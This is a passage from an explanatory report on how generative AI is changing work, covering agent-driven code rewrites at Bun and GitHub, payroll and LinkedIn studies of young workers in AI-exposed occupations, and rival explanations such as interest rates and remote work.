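OpenAI also has a financial interest in these results because it sells Codex. Every statistic in the Codex paper comes from the company, as The Next Web points out, and the two outside academics worked on it as paid contractors. Outsiders can't easily check the counts because they have no access to the messages. Given that interest, the paper's less flattering figures, such as the 1.9% for legal teams, are easier to trust than its growth rates.

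### Eight months inside one company

Message counts don't measure how doing other occupations' work changes a person's working day. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business spent eight months of 2025 observing a US technology company with 200 employees. They held 40 long interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations, according to Fortune (2026). The company paid for AI subscriptions and let employees decide whether to use them.

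Tech Brew (2026) reports that product managers started writing code. According to Counts, who writes for the university, employees in general worked faster, took on a broader range of tasks and extended their work into more hours of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026) quotes a passage describing how they ran several agents at once and revived tasks they had long put off.

In this company, then, people mostly took on other occupations' tasks in addition to their existing work. Product managers who wrote code therefore probably didn't always save engineers the same amount of work, because some of the code was likely for things nobody would otherwise have built. Somebody also has to review the code, and Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. A wider job doesn't necessarily pay more either, since in Gans's model easy extra tasks such as simple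 scripts don't raise the wage.

Ye and Ranganathan saw people do other occupations' work, which OpenAI could only infer from messages. But their research is still in progress and covers only one company. Without a similar company that had no AI, they can't say how much the jobs would have widened without it. Product managers at a technology company also work next to engineers all day, so taking on engineering work was a small step for them.

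A larger but less detailed survey found a similar pattern. Atlassian, which sells software for teams, surveyed 1,000 US office workers in May and June 2026. The heaviest AI users were nearly twice as likely to take on other teams' work and twice as likely to handle specialised tasks without asking an expert. However, 92% of all respondents said their job had grown beyond its original description in the past year, which suggests that much of the growth has little to do with AI. Some people may also use AI heavily because their employer has given them more to do.

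### Automation and augmentation in Claude's records

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classes a use as automation if the person hands over a task, and as augmentation if the person and Claude work through it together. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, 77% of business uses through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, were automation. On the Claude.ai website and app, the figure was about 50%.

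Later reports don't show a steady move towards automation. According to Anthropic (2026), augmentation rose slightly in February 2026, both through the API and on Claude.ai, where it went from 52% of conversations to 53% in three months. PPC Land reports that automation fell sharply in the API data but attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations at a higher rate and made other changes to its method, which will make the figures harder to compare over time.

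These categories describe conversations, not jobs. A developer who gives an agent a whole feature to build counts as automating, even if she is a hybrid builder whose employer now values her more. Five analysts who work closely with Claude count as augmenting, even if their company has dismissed three others. The share of automation is therefore a poor guide to which arm of the K a worker is on.

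Surveys of employers have a similar weakness, since managers may be more comfortable reporting augmentation than replacement. TechInformed describes a working paper by researchers at the US Census Bureau and the University of Maryland in which 66% of firms that saw any effect of AI on tasks reported only augmentation. The result still suggests that outright replacement was not yet the usual experience.

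### Two very large rewrites

Two software projects from 2026 show how much work one engineer can hand over to AI. Both involved rewriting a large program in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many kinds of memory error.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner directed Claude agents to translate Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner had written the first version of Bun by himself in a year. For the translation, he first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and another corrected them. Up to about 64 agents worked at once.

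Sumner mostly supervised the process and didn't correct the code by hand. When agents began to overwrite one another's work, he changed their instructions. When they wrote long comments to justify clumsy workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed such a comment. He merged the new version only after it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on some systems.

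The other project moved the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent from the language TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub, a senior engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led it. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. The table's figures come from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) and Sumner's own account.

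| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate | More than 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 at API prices | About $120,000 |
| People | One engineer directing the agents, with a team that maintains the result | One engineer doing most of it in about three weeks of his own time, with a team behind him |
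| Engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

Toub's team replaced one component at a time while continuing to release new versions. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests and says that people reviewed the work.

Neither man was doing another occupation's work. Sumner knew Bun better than anyone and had already translated a similar tool between languages by hand, so he could recognise a bad translation. Both cases show specialists directing agents, much as Ide and Talamàs's model predicts, and provide little evidence about generalists.

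Rewriting also suits agents unusually well. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old program serves as a specification for the new one, whereas nobody can fully specify in advance how a new product should feel to use. Agents still tend to miss behaviour that is only implicit in the old system. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the Bun rewrite introduced, all since fixed. In one, the agents left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects ran into the limit.

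The estimates of time saved come from the engineers themselves, and nobody did the same work without AI to compare. The estimates may be too low, since such projects used to overrun badly. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a planned nine months could become more than two years. But Bun's agents didn't necessarily take a year's work from three engineers, because Sumner says that without the agents his team would have kept the old code and gone on fixing its bugs. In both projects, cheaper work led to more work getting done, which is how employment can hold up in the model by Garicano and colleagues.

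Work remained after the translation was finished. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) found that the team had still not published a numbered release two months after Sumner merged the new code. Open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Lockwood adds that the $165,000 seems to leave out the cost of the machines that ran the tests. However, Anthropic has used the new version inside its own coding agent, Claude Code, since June, and Willison confirmed this by inspecting his copy.

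Both accounts come from people with a stake in the result. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used a model it had not yet released. Microsoft sells Copilot. An engineer whose agents spent $165,000 on a program that didn't work would have little reason to write about it, so we can't tell from the published cases how often such projects succeed. Some other successes needed more people. Shopify's Shop app, also on Engineer's Codex's list, took a core team of six engineers 12 weeks, which may be a better guide for an ordinary company than one engineer working for 11 days.

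## Payroll and résumé records: junior and senior workers

Unlike AI companies' records of what people ask AI to do, payrolls and online résumés show who has a job, for millions of people at a time. They list ages and job titles but very little about how deep or broad a person's skills are, so the economists who use them mostly compare junior workers with senior ones.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

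The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. It covers full-time workers under 70 at firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million people a month. In the 2025 version, the monthly sample included 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25. The US government's monthly household survey reaches only about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to track young programmers separately.

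Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into fifths by their 2023 exposure scores. Cleaners and plumbers are in the least exposed fifth and software developers in the most exposed. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 4%. The payrolls therefore contain no sign of mass job losses from AI.

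Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 890 in June 2026. If their number had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs, it would have reached 1,100. The shortfall of 210 is 19% of 1,100, which is now the study's main figure.

This is a K by the strict definition, but only among the young. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, much as it did elsewhere. The contrast between young and older workers also appears within single occupations. In the November 2025 version, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers had grown. Among health aides, whose work is barely exposed to AI,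 employment grew faster for the young than for older workers.

Firms opened this gap by cutting their hiring of young people more sharply in exposed occupations, not by dismissing them. Since 2022 both hiring and departures have slowed across the sample, and young workers' departures slowed at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. A 23-year-old programmer already in work has therefore been fairly safe, while a graduate applying for the same job has faced a much smaller intake.

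### From 16% to 19%

The November 2025 version reported a relative fall of 16%, which isn't directly comparable with the 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the 16% by comparing young workers in more and less exposed occupations inside the same firm in the same month, while the 19% has no such adjustment. On the unadjusted measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

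The adjustment accounts for shocks to individual firms. Suppose a software company loses its biggest customer and cuts hiring by a third in every department. Most of its young staff are programmers, so a plain comparison would show a fall in AI-exposed work that AI did not cause. Comparing the company's young programmers with its young cleaners removes the shock, because it hit both groups. The method needs firms that employ people at every level of exposure, so it reveals little about small software companies that employ only programmers.

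The evidence has weakened in the adjusted estimates. The table shows the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds relative to the least exposed occupations in the same firm. Figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.

| Version and rule for including firms | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, strict rule | −11.7 | −10.5 |
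| August 2026, same strict rule | −5.3 (could be zero) | −12.8 |
| August 2026, looser rule that keeps more firms | −6.8 | −11.3 |

For the second most exposed fifth, the estimate held up. For the most exposed fifth, which includes software developers, it halved, and under the strict rule it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Changes in how Brynjolfsson and colleagues prepared the data probably explain part of this. ADP has no job title for about 30% of workers. The 2025 versions left those people out, while the new one uses a title from another point in their record where it can. This choice also affects the plain result, in which young people's employment in the most exposed fifth is down 12% with the filled-in titles and 8% without them.

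If the gap within firms is smaller than the overall gap, some of the overall gap probably lies between firms. Firms with many young people in exposed jobs may have cut their hiring of young people in every kind of job. If they did so because they were quickest to use AI, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, but if they had some other trouble, the unadjusted 19% overstates that effect.

Education raises a similar difficulty. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference shrank to 9 points. If something besides AI harmed recent graduates, such as lost schooling in the pandemic, 9 is the better estimate. If AI is replacing the knowledge that degrees teach,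 the adjustment removes some of its effect and 18 is better. It is hard to tell which is right because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar jobs to compare. Adjusting for interest rates or remote work hardly changes the gap, although exposed occupations had begun to lose ground before ChatGPT.

ADP's customers are also larger than the typical American firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, employment growth in the fifths most and least exposed to AI differed by 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 in the survey, a difference within the survey's margin of error. Most of the disagreement came from education, health and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, where many technical people work, the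 two sources nearly matched, at 23 points and 21. The payroll result is therefore more convincing for technical work than for young Americans in general. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026.

### Jobs where AI automates and jobs where it helps

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the way people use AI in an occupation is related to employment there. For each occupation, they used the Anthropic Economic Index to find the share of related Claude conversations that automate tasks and the share that augment them. They estimated how each share relates to employment, holding the other share and total use constant. The table shows how much employment changed between November 2022 and June 2026 for each standard deviation an occupation is above average on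 a measure.

| Age | More automating use | More augmenting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

The losses linked to automation are large for the youngest workers, smaller for those in their late twenties and indistinguishable from zero for those over 40. The gains linked to augmentation are small, and they are statistically significant only for workers over 40. Results from later releases of the index are similar. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI itself plays a part, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates or worse schooling would hurt young people mainly in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude.

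The evidence for the upper arm of the K is weaker. In a simpler comparison, young people's employment grew fastest in some of the occupations with the most augmenting use. But the occupations that rank low on augmentation mostly have very little Claude use, so a low score partly reflects low AI use rather than AI replacing workers.

### Firms that hired people to install AI

ADP conceals the names of its customers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Two Harvard economists, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025, updated May 2026), made that comparison in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used LinkedIn résumés collected by Revelio Labs and almost 200 million job adverts from the same firms. The résumés cover about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms between 2015 and early 2025.

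A firm counted as an adopter of generative AI if it had posted at least one advert for a "GenAI integrator", a person whose job is to build the technology into the firm's own work. A search for words such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM" found 603,152 adverts, and a language model picked out the 131,845 that described a real integrator job. These came from 10,433 firms, which made up fewer than 4% of the firms studied but had 16% of the jobs.

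Many firms use AI without advertising for anyone to install it. Hosseini and Lichtinger count these firms as non-adopters, which probably makes the measured difference between the groups too small. As a check, they looked at how workers describe their own jobs on LinkedIn. From early 2021 to late 2024, the share of descriptions that mention generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and by 0.7 points at other firms, so the adverts seem to identify firms where work changed.

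The study uses Revelio's seniority score, which has seven levels and is based on a person's current job, career history and age. The bottom two levels count as junior. Everyone from associate upwards counts as senior, which can include people only a few years into their careers.

Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. At the start of 2023 it began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued on the same trend.

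A firm that shrank for its own reasons would lose juniors and seniors alike, so Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared the two groups inside each firm. In an invented example, junior employment falls by 6% and senior employment grows by 5% at a firm that adopts AI, a difference of −11 points. At a similar firm without AI, junior employment stays level and senior employment grows by 2%, a difference of −2 points, so the adopter's gap is 9 points worse for juniors. The real estimate was also a relative fall of about 9% in junior employment, after they allowed for industry trends that affected juniors and seniors differently. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at adopters fell by about 7% in exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones, again compared with other firms, while senior employment in the exposed occupations kept growing.

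Most of the fall came from hiring, as in the ADP payrolls. Adopters each took on about four fewer juniors a quarter than if they had followed the non-adopters. This was a drop of roughly 25%, since adopters hired about 15 juniors a quarter on average. Hosseini and Lichtinger put it at about 80% because they divide by the average for all firms, which are much smaller and hired about five. The lower figure also fits the other results better. About one fewer junior a quarter also left each adopter, so the net loss was roughly three a quarter, or 17 over six quarters, which is about 8% of the 225 or so juniors at an average adopter.

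Adopters average 546 employees against 108 at other firms, juniors make up a smaller share of their staff (41% against 55%), and about half of them are in information or professional services. Their junior jobs may have fallen because firms that had already decided to rely on experienced staff were more likely to advertise for an AI integrator. Adopters and other firms followed parallel paths before 2023, which makes this explanation less likely, but adopters could have changed their plans that year. The fall came surprisingly quickly, within months of ChatGPT's release, and Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. The 9% fall is relative to other firms, which may have hired some of the people adopters turned away, so it doesn't mean that the country has 9% fewer junior jobs.

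### Displacement, productivity and reallocation

Hosseini and Lichtinger explain the fall with a model in which a firm's tasks run from simple to complex. Juniors do the tasks below a certain level of complexity and seniors do the rest. Adopting AI affects the firm's demand for juniors in three ways.

Displacement is the loss of the simplest tasks, which AI now does alone. It always reduces demand for juniors, and in the model it leaves seniors untouched because they do the hardest tasks. Productivity is the effect of AI's help with the tasks that juniors keep. It makes juniors faster, so fewer of them can do the same work. Reallocation favours juniors. If AI helps juniors more than seniors, as the early trials suggest, juniors can take over some tasks that used to be too hard for them.

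The model holds the firm's total output fixed. For each task that juniors keep, the labour needed after adoption, as a share of the labour needed before, is:

ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ−1)

Here δ (delta) is the proportion by which AI speeds juniors up, and σ measures how easily the firm can replace one task with another, not one kind of worker with another as in the pay-gap equation. The term ρ (rho) is at most 1 and falls as AI makes production cheaper, because the firm then relies more on the work that AI does. If the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions, σ is 0 and ρ is 1, so juniors who are 25% faster need 1/1.25, or 80%, of the time. At σ = 1 the speed-up cancels out and only ρ matters, so demand for juniors still falls. Faster juniors can be worth hiring in larger numbers only if σ is above 1, meaning the firm can easily do more of their kind of work and less of another.

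### Why trials and job records disagree

Novices gained most in the trials of AI assistants, but payroll records show them losing jobs. Both can happen at the same firm. For example, a firm might need 100 units of junior work a month and employ 100 juniors, who do one unit each. If AI takes over 20 units and makes juniors 25% faster at the other 80, the firm needs only 64 juniors. Displacement accounts for 20 of the 36 lost jobs and higher productivity for the other 16.

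A trial at this firm that gave the tool to some of the juniors and left everybody's tasks unchanged would have correctly found that juniors with AI worked 25% faster. But a trial that fixes the list of tasks and the number of staff can't measure the 20 units that leave the list or the 16 people whom the speed-up makes unnecessary. In this firm, a bigger speed-up for juniors would eliminate more junior jobs.

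The firm could keep all 100 juniors by selling more or by giving them work that seniors do now. If it relied on sales alone, it would have to increase output by 56%, because 64 juniors can now produce what 100 did (100/64 = 1.56). A young software company might manage that, but a firm that keeps the books of 500 local shops probably wouldn't. If it relied on senior work instead, the 100 juniors, working 25% faster, could do 125 units, so they would need 45 units of former senior work on top of their remaining 80. That is more than twice the 20 units they lost to AI, and it would leave the seniors with less to do.

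Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for both kinds of movement in a sample of 355,013 adverts from 1,000 firms. They used a language model to match each advert to tasks in O*NET, then compared the tasks before and after ChatGPT's release. Tasks that AI can do became less common in junior adverts at adopters, relative to other firms, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. In senior adverts, such tasks changed little and, if anything, became slightly more common. This is direct evidence of displacement, but not strong evidence, because the result for juniors alone is only borderline statistically significant.

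The adverts showed no sign that senior work was moving to juniors. Tasks that had mostly appeared in senior adverts before ChatGPT did not become more common in junior ones at firms that adopted AI, and the estimates were slightly negative. But the margin of error was about 6 points either way, so a shift as large as the measured displacement could have gone undetected. Adverts also describe the job a firm means to fill, so they would not capture a junior who starts doing senior work after she arrives, as some of the product managers who began writing code did.

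### The Census Bureau and other countries

Neither ADP's customers nor LinkedIn's users are a random sample, so government records are a useful check. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper by Tucker (2026), uses the bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators to study hiring. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, it found similar patterns by age and industry and fewer young people entering entry-level work. Young workers were no more likely than before to age out of the group or move to other kinds of occupation, which rules out two ways their numbers could fall without a change in hiring.

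These records represent the whole country better than either private source, but they group people by industry, not occupation. A software company's programmers and receptionists would then be counted as equally exposed to AI, which blurs the comparison. Agreement between the sources on the direction of the change is therefore more informative than the size of the change.

Klein Teeselink (2025), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, also used LinkedIn data and found that entry-level employment fell in AI-exposed work in Britain. This counts against purely American explanations, such as the 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive for US firms. It is weaker evidence that the method is sound, because flaws in LinkedIn data, such as people updating their profiles late, could affect both countries.

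Results differ elsewhere in Europe. In a Swedish study summarised by Hosseini and Lichtinger, Lodefalk and colleagues used government registers to compare workers at the same employer. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of workers over 50 rose slightly. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on the pay or hours of entry-level workers. Their result deserves weight because they asked workers directly about their use of AI and linked the answers to pay records. AI may affect young workers less in some labour markets than in others, or the studies may disagree because they measure AI use differently.

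### Pay

If firms want fewer young workers, the pay-gap equation implies that young workers' relative pay should fall. Using evidence on occupations' exposure to AI, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025) argue in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* that AI has begun to lower pay.

In the ADP payrolls, by contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay trends by age or exposure. Average pay can hide a fall in starting pay when the mix of workers changes. Suppose a team has six established workers on $60,000 and four recruits on $50,000, for an average of $56,000. The next year it again has six established workers on $60,000, but only two recruits, on $47,000. Starting pay has fallen by 6%, but the team's average has risen to $56,750 because recruits make up a smaller share of it.

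Brynjolfsson and colleagues knew of this problem and looked at recruits separately. They found no clear link between an occupation's exposure and the starting pay of young people, while for older recruits starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs at every age. These results still disagree with those of Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín. ADP's figures have the advantage of recording what firms paid, but they cover only base salary, not bonuses or shares. Bonuses and shares are largest in well-paid exposed jobs such as software, and a firm that wanted to pay recruits less might cut them first.

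Pay may also be slow to move because firms dislike cutting it, even for new recruits. When they need fewer people, they may hire fewer at the old rate, so the effect appears in employment first and in pay later, if at all. Autor and Thompson's work on accounting and inventory clerks suggests another possibility. If AI removes easy tasks from some exposed jobs and expert tasks from others, pay will rise in the first group and fall in the second, and the average will barely change.

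### Age as a stand-in for skill

The claim about specialists and generalists is about the mix of skills within a job, which none of these studies measures. Age and seniority are only a rough guide to that mix. Deep skill usually takes years to build, but some people acquire it early and others never do.

An age gap could arise even if employers had no preference for age. Suppose a firm has ten specialists, two of them young, and ten generalists, six of them young. It then replaces half the generalists in each age group with AI. The number of young workers falls from eight to five, or 38%, and the number of older workers from twelve to ten, or 17%. Researchers who had only the workers' ages would conclude that AI hurts the young, although the firm chose whom to replace by skill.

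In the ADP data, employment of older workers in exposed occupations did not fall, which counts against this simple version. But firms have adjusted by hiring less. If they stopped recruiting generalists but dismissed nobody, older generalists would keep their jobs for now, and the whole loss would fall on young people trying to enter those occupations. The records would look much the same whether employers were avoiding inexperienced workers or workers with shallow skills.

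Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest to measuring skill when they compare codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, with tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. They used a language model to score more than 7,500 job titles on both. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. After they adjusted for the share of graduates, only the result for older workers remained.

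This isn't clearly an advantage for specialists. The language model's instructions class programming, mathematics, engineering and systems analysis as codified, and negotiation, coordination, coaching and solving ill-defined problems as tacit. Someone with deep technical skill and little else could therefore fall on the codified side. The tacit skills resemble those a hybrid builder needs to interview customers and decide what to build, or those a senior engineer uses when a system fails in a way the manual doesn't cover.

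Hosseini and Lichtinger's results by university suggest that the risk also varied among junior workers. At firms that adopted AI, juniors from middle-ranking universities lost most, and those from the most and least prestigious ones lost less. If AI simply replaced the less able, losses should have been largest among graduates of the least prestigious universities, although prestige is only a rough sign of ability.

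Experience does not protect all workers equally. In occupations where few workers have degrees, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends past the 22-to-25 group to workers up to the age of 30. Workers may gain fewer skills that AI lacks from five or six years in a clerical job than from the same time in engineering.

ADP's records contain more than 7,000 standardised job titles, some as narrow as "search engine optimization specialist". Brynjolfsson and colleagues merge these titles into occupations before they compare employment. Researchers could instead compare young people with narrow titles to those with broad titles at the same firm. A narrow title does not guarantee deep skill, but it distinguishes specialists from generalists better than age does.

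## Rival explanations and economy-wide statistics

Payroll records show that employment among young people has weakened in occupations exposed to AI, but not why. In the same few years American employers went through a pandemic, a hiring boom, a move to home working and the sharpest rise in interest rates for four decades. Economists who doubt that AI is the main cause argue that hiring slowed too early for ChatGPT to explain it.

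### Hiring fell before ChatGPT

The US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) used more than 238 million American job adverts to see which date better fits the fall in hiring. Adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell steeply for the rest of that year.

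They also doubt that firms could have replaced people so fast. Among software engineers and customer-service workers, almost half of the fall in young people's employment had happened by June 2023. That August, OpenAI first sold a version of ChatGPT with the security guarantees that large companies want. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

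Both economists work for Google, Curto Millet as its chief economist. Google sells AI and benefits if people blame interest rates for graduates' troubles, but other researchers have found the same order of events in different data. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) calculated the chance that a worker in each broad occupation was claiming unemployment benefit in a given month. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in others. The gap shrank from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 and 2024. The risk rose most in computing and mathematical work, and it levelled off after ChatGPT came out. In computing, it kept rising in only a few states, including California and Washington, so AI may have played a part there. This team also has ties to the industry, as Frank has posts at Microsoft's AI Economy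 Institute and the University of Pittsburgh, and a co-author works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the study's LinkedIn profiles.

Those profiles, of about 10.6 million people, contain evidence for both sides. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 took fewer highly exposed jobs than earlier graduates had, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT was released. But graduates who went into exposed jobs had always found work faster than their classmates, and in the classes of 2023 and 2024 they took longer. Frank and colleagues also matched the profiles to university syllabuses. After ChatGPT, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed tasks, such as writing and coding, earned more in their first jobs and found them sooner. The differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that AI has made such courses worthless.

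### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how a fall in hiring at every level can look like a fall in demand for the young. Imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The group aged 26 to 30 loses its oldest members but gains the former 25-year-olds, so it stays the same size. A researcher with only the payroll data might conclude that demand had fallen for young workers in particular.

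Job adverts for junior and senior roles in the occupations most exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and junior adverts stabilised sooner. This fits a general hiring freeze better than a technology that favours experienced workers.

A hiring freeze could create the age gap without AI. People usually enter jobs that need a degree at 22 or later, so a freeze shrinks the 22-to-25 group faster in those jobs than in jobs that people enter at 18. Exposed jobs are more likely to need a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the gap between more and less exposed occupations also appears among jobs that don't require a degree, where the difference in starting age matters much less.

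### Interest rates

Higher interest rates explain the pattern only if they hurt exposed jobs more than others. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They regard these industries as the most sensitive to the cost of borrowing. Adverts for exposed jobs also fell further than adverts for other jobs in early 2020, too early for generative AI to be the cause.

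Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied by estimating how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. Exposed occupations are on average less sensitive than others by this measure, because rates matter most in work such as construction. When the August revision accounted for this sensitivity, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed young workers narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

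Both sides rely on a 2020 study of interest rates by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite it for the finding that rate rises hit workers in easily automated tasks harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use its estimates for each occupation. Those estimates cover the period before 2020, mainly capture effects on industries that make goods, and don't separate young workers from old ones. Software start-ups that relied on investors' money in 2022 may have been far more sensitive to rates than the estimates imply, so the unchanged gap is only modest evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

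In mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. By November 2022 it had returned to that level. If firms had only been correcting pandemic over-hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but by June 2026 relative employment had fallen about 17 points further, even though interest rates had stabilised and then come down. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo still blamed a weak market in which firms hire and dismiss few people. Such a market can outlast high interest rates, but it doesn't by itself explain why exposed occupations fare worse.

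Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether interest rates hurt AI-adopting firms more than others. They used surprises in Federal Reserve policy, which economists measure from financial market movements around each announcement. If adopters were more sensitive to interest rates, their junior employment should have reacted more strongly to these surprises than other firms' did, but it did not. Adopters tend to be large, and other research finds that large firms react less. But the Fed raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023, and firms may react differently to a rise of that size than to a surprise of a fraction of a point.

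In a second test, Hosseini and Lichtinger aligned firms by the quarter in which each first advertised for someone to install generative AI. In the eight quarters before that date, junior employment at those firms followed the same trend as at other firms. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after eight quarters. A rise in interest rates reaches every firm at the same time, so it does not easily explain a decline that follows each firm's own date of adoption. But a firm reorganising around experienced staff might cut junior hiring and install AI as parts of the same plan.

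### A fall that starts in 2024

In their February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm in the same month and found that young people's relative employment in exposed jobs fell noticeably only from 2024. They accept that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the decline before 2024.

The later date in the within-firm estimates makes AI a more plausible cause, because firms had better tools by 2024 and more time to adopt them. But those estimates weakened in the August revision, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that these estimates are more sensitive than the simple comparisons to how they prepare the data.

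Swedish evidence suggests how both explanations could be partly right. Sweden's central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.6 million adverts from the country's largest recruitment site. After the rate rise, adverts in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 12% relative to the rest. After ChatGPT's release they fell by roughly another 6%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Within the same employers, however, the relative number of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs changed little at first, then dropped quickly from 2024, reaching the 5.5% shortfall of early 2025. Higher interest rates may have reduced the number of vacancies, and AI may later have changed who filled them.

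The Swedish result depends partly on how the researchers measure exposure. When they used the scores by Eloundou and colleagues instead of their own, more of the fall in adverts came after ChatGPT. Exposed and unexposed jobs were also following somewhat different trends before 2022. In Finland, researchers who used the same kind of comparison within employers found no effect on young workers.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, also favour a later date. They scored the tasks in each of 9.4 million American adverts, instead of giving every job in an occupation the same score. Firms began to shift their adverts away from exposed jobs after the third quarter of 2023, about when OpenAI launched its product for large companies. This finding is about the mix of adverts and the spring 2022 peak is about their number, so both can be true.

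### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler propose a different cause, remote work. They argue that people who work from home are harder to train and supervise, which makes beginners less attractive to hire. They cite a study by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues in which engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their work, and younger engineers benefited most. Emanuel and colleagues also estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019.

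Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries the junior share of new hires began to fall in late 2022 and ended up 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Whatever the cause, hiring by seniority was K-shaped, with the number of entry-level hires 14% to 29% below its earlier average and the number of senior hires 5% to 21% above it.

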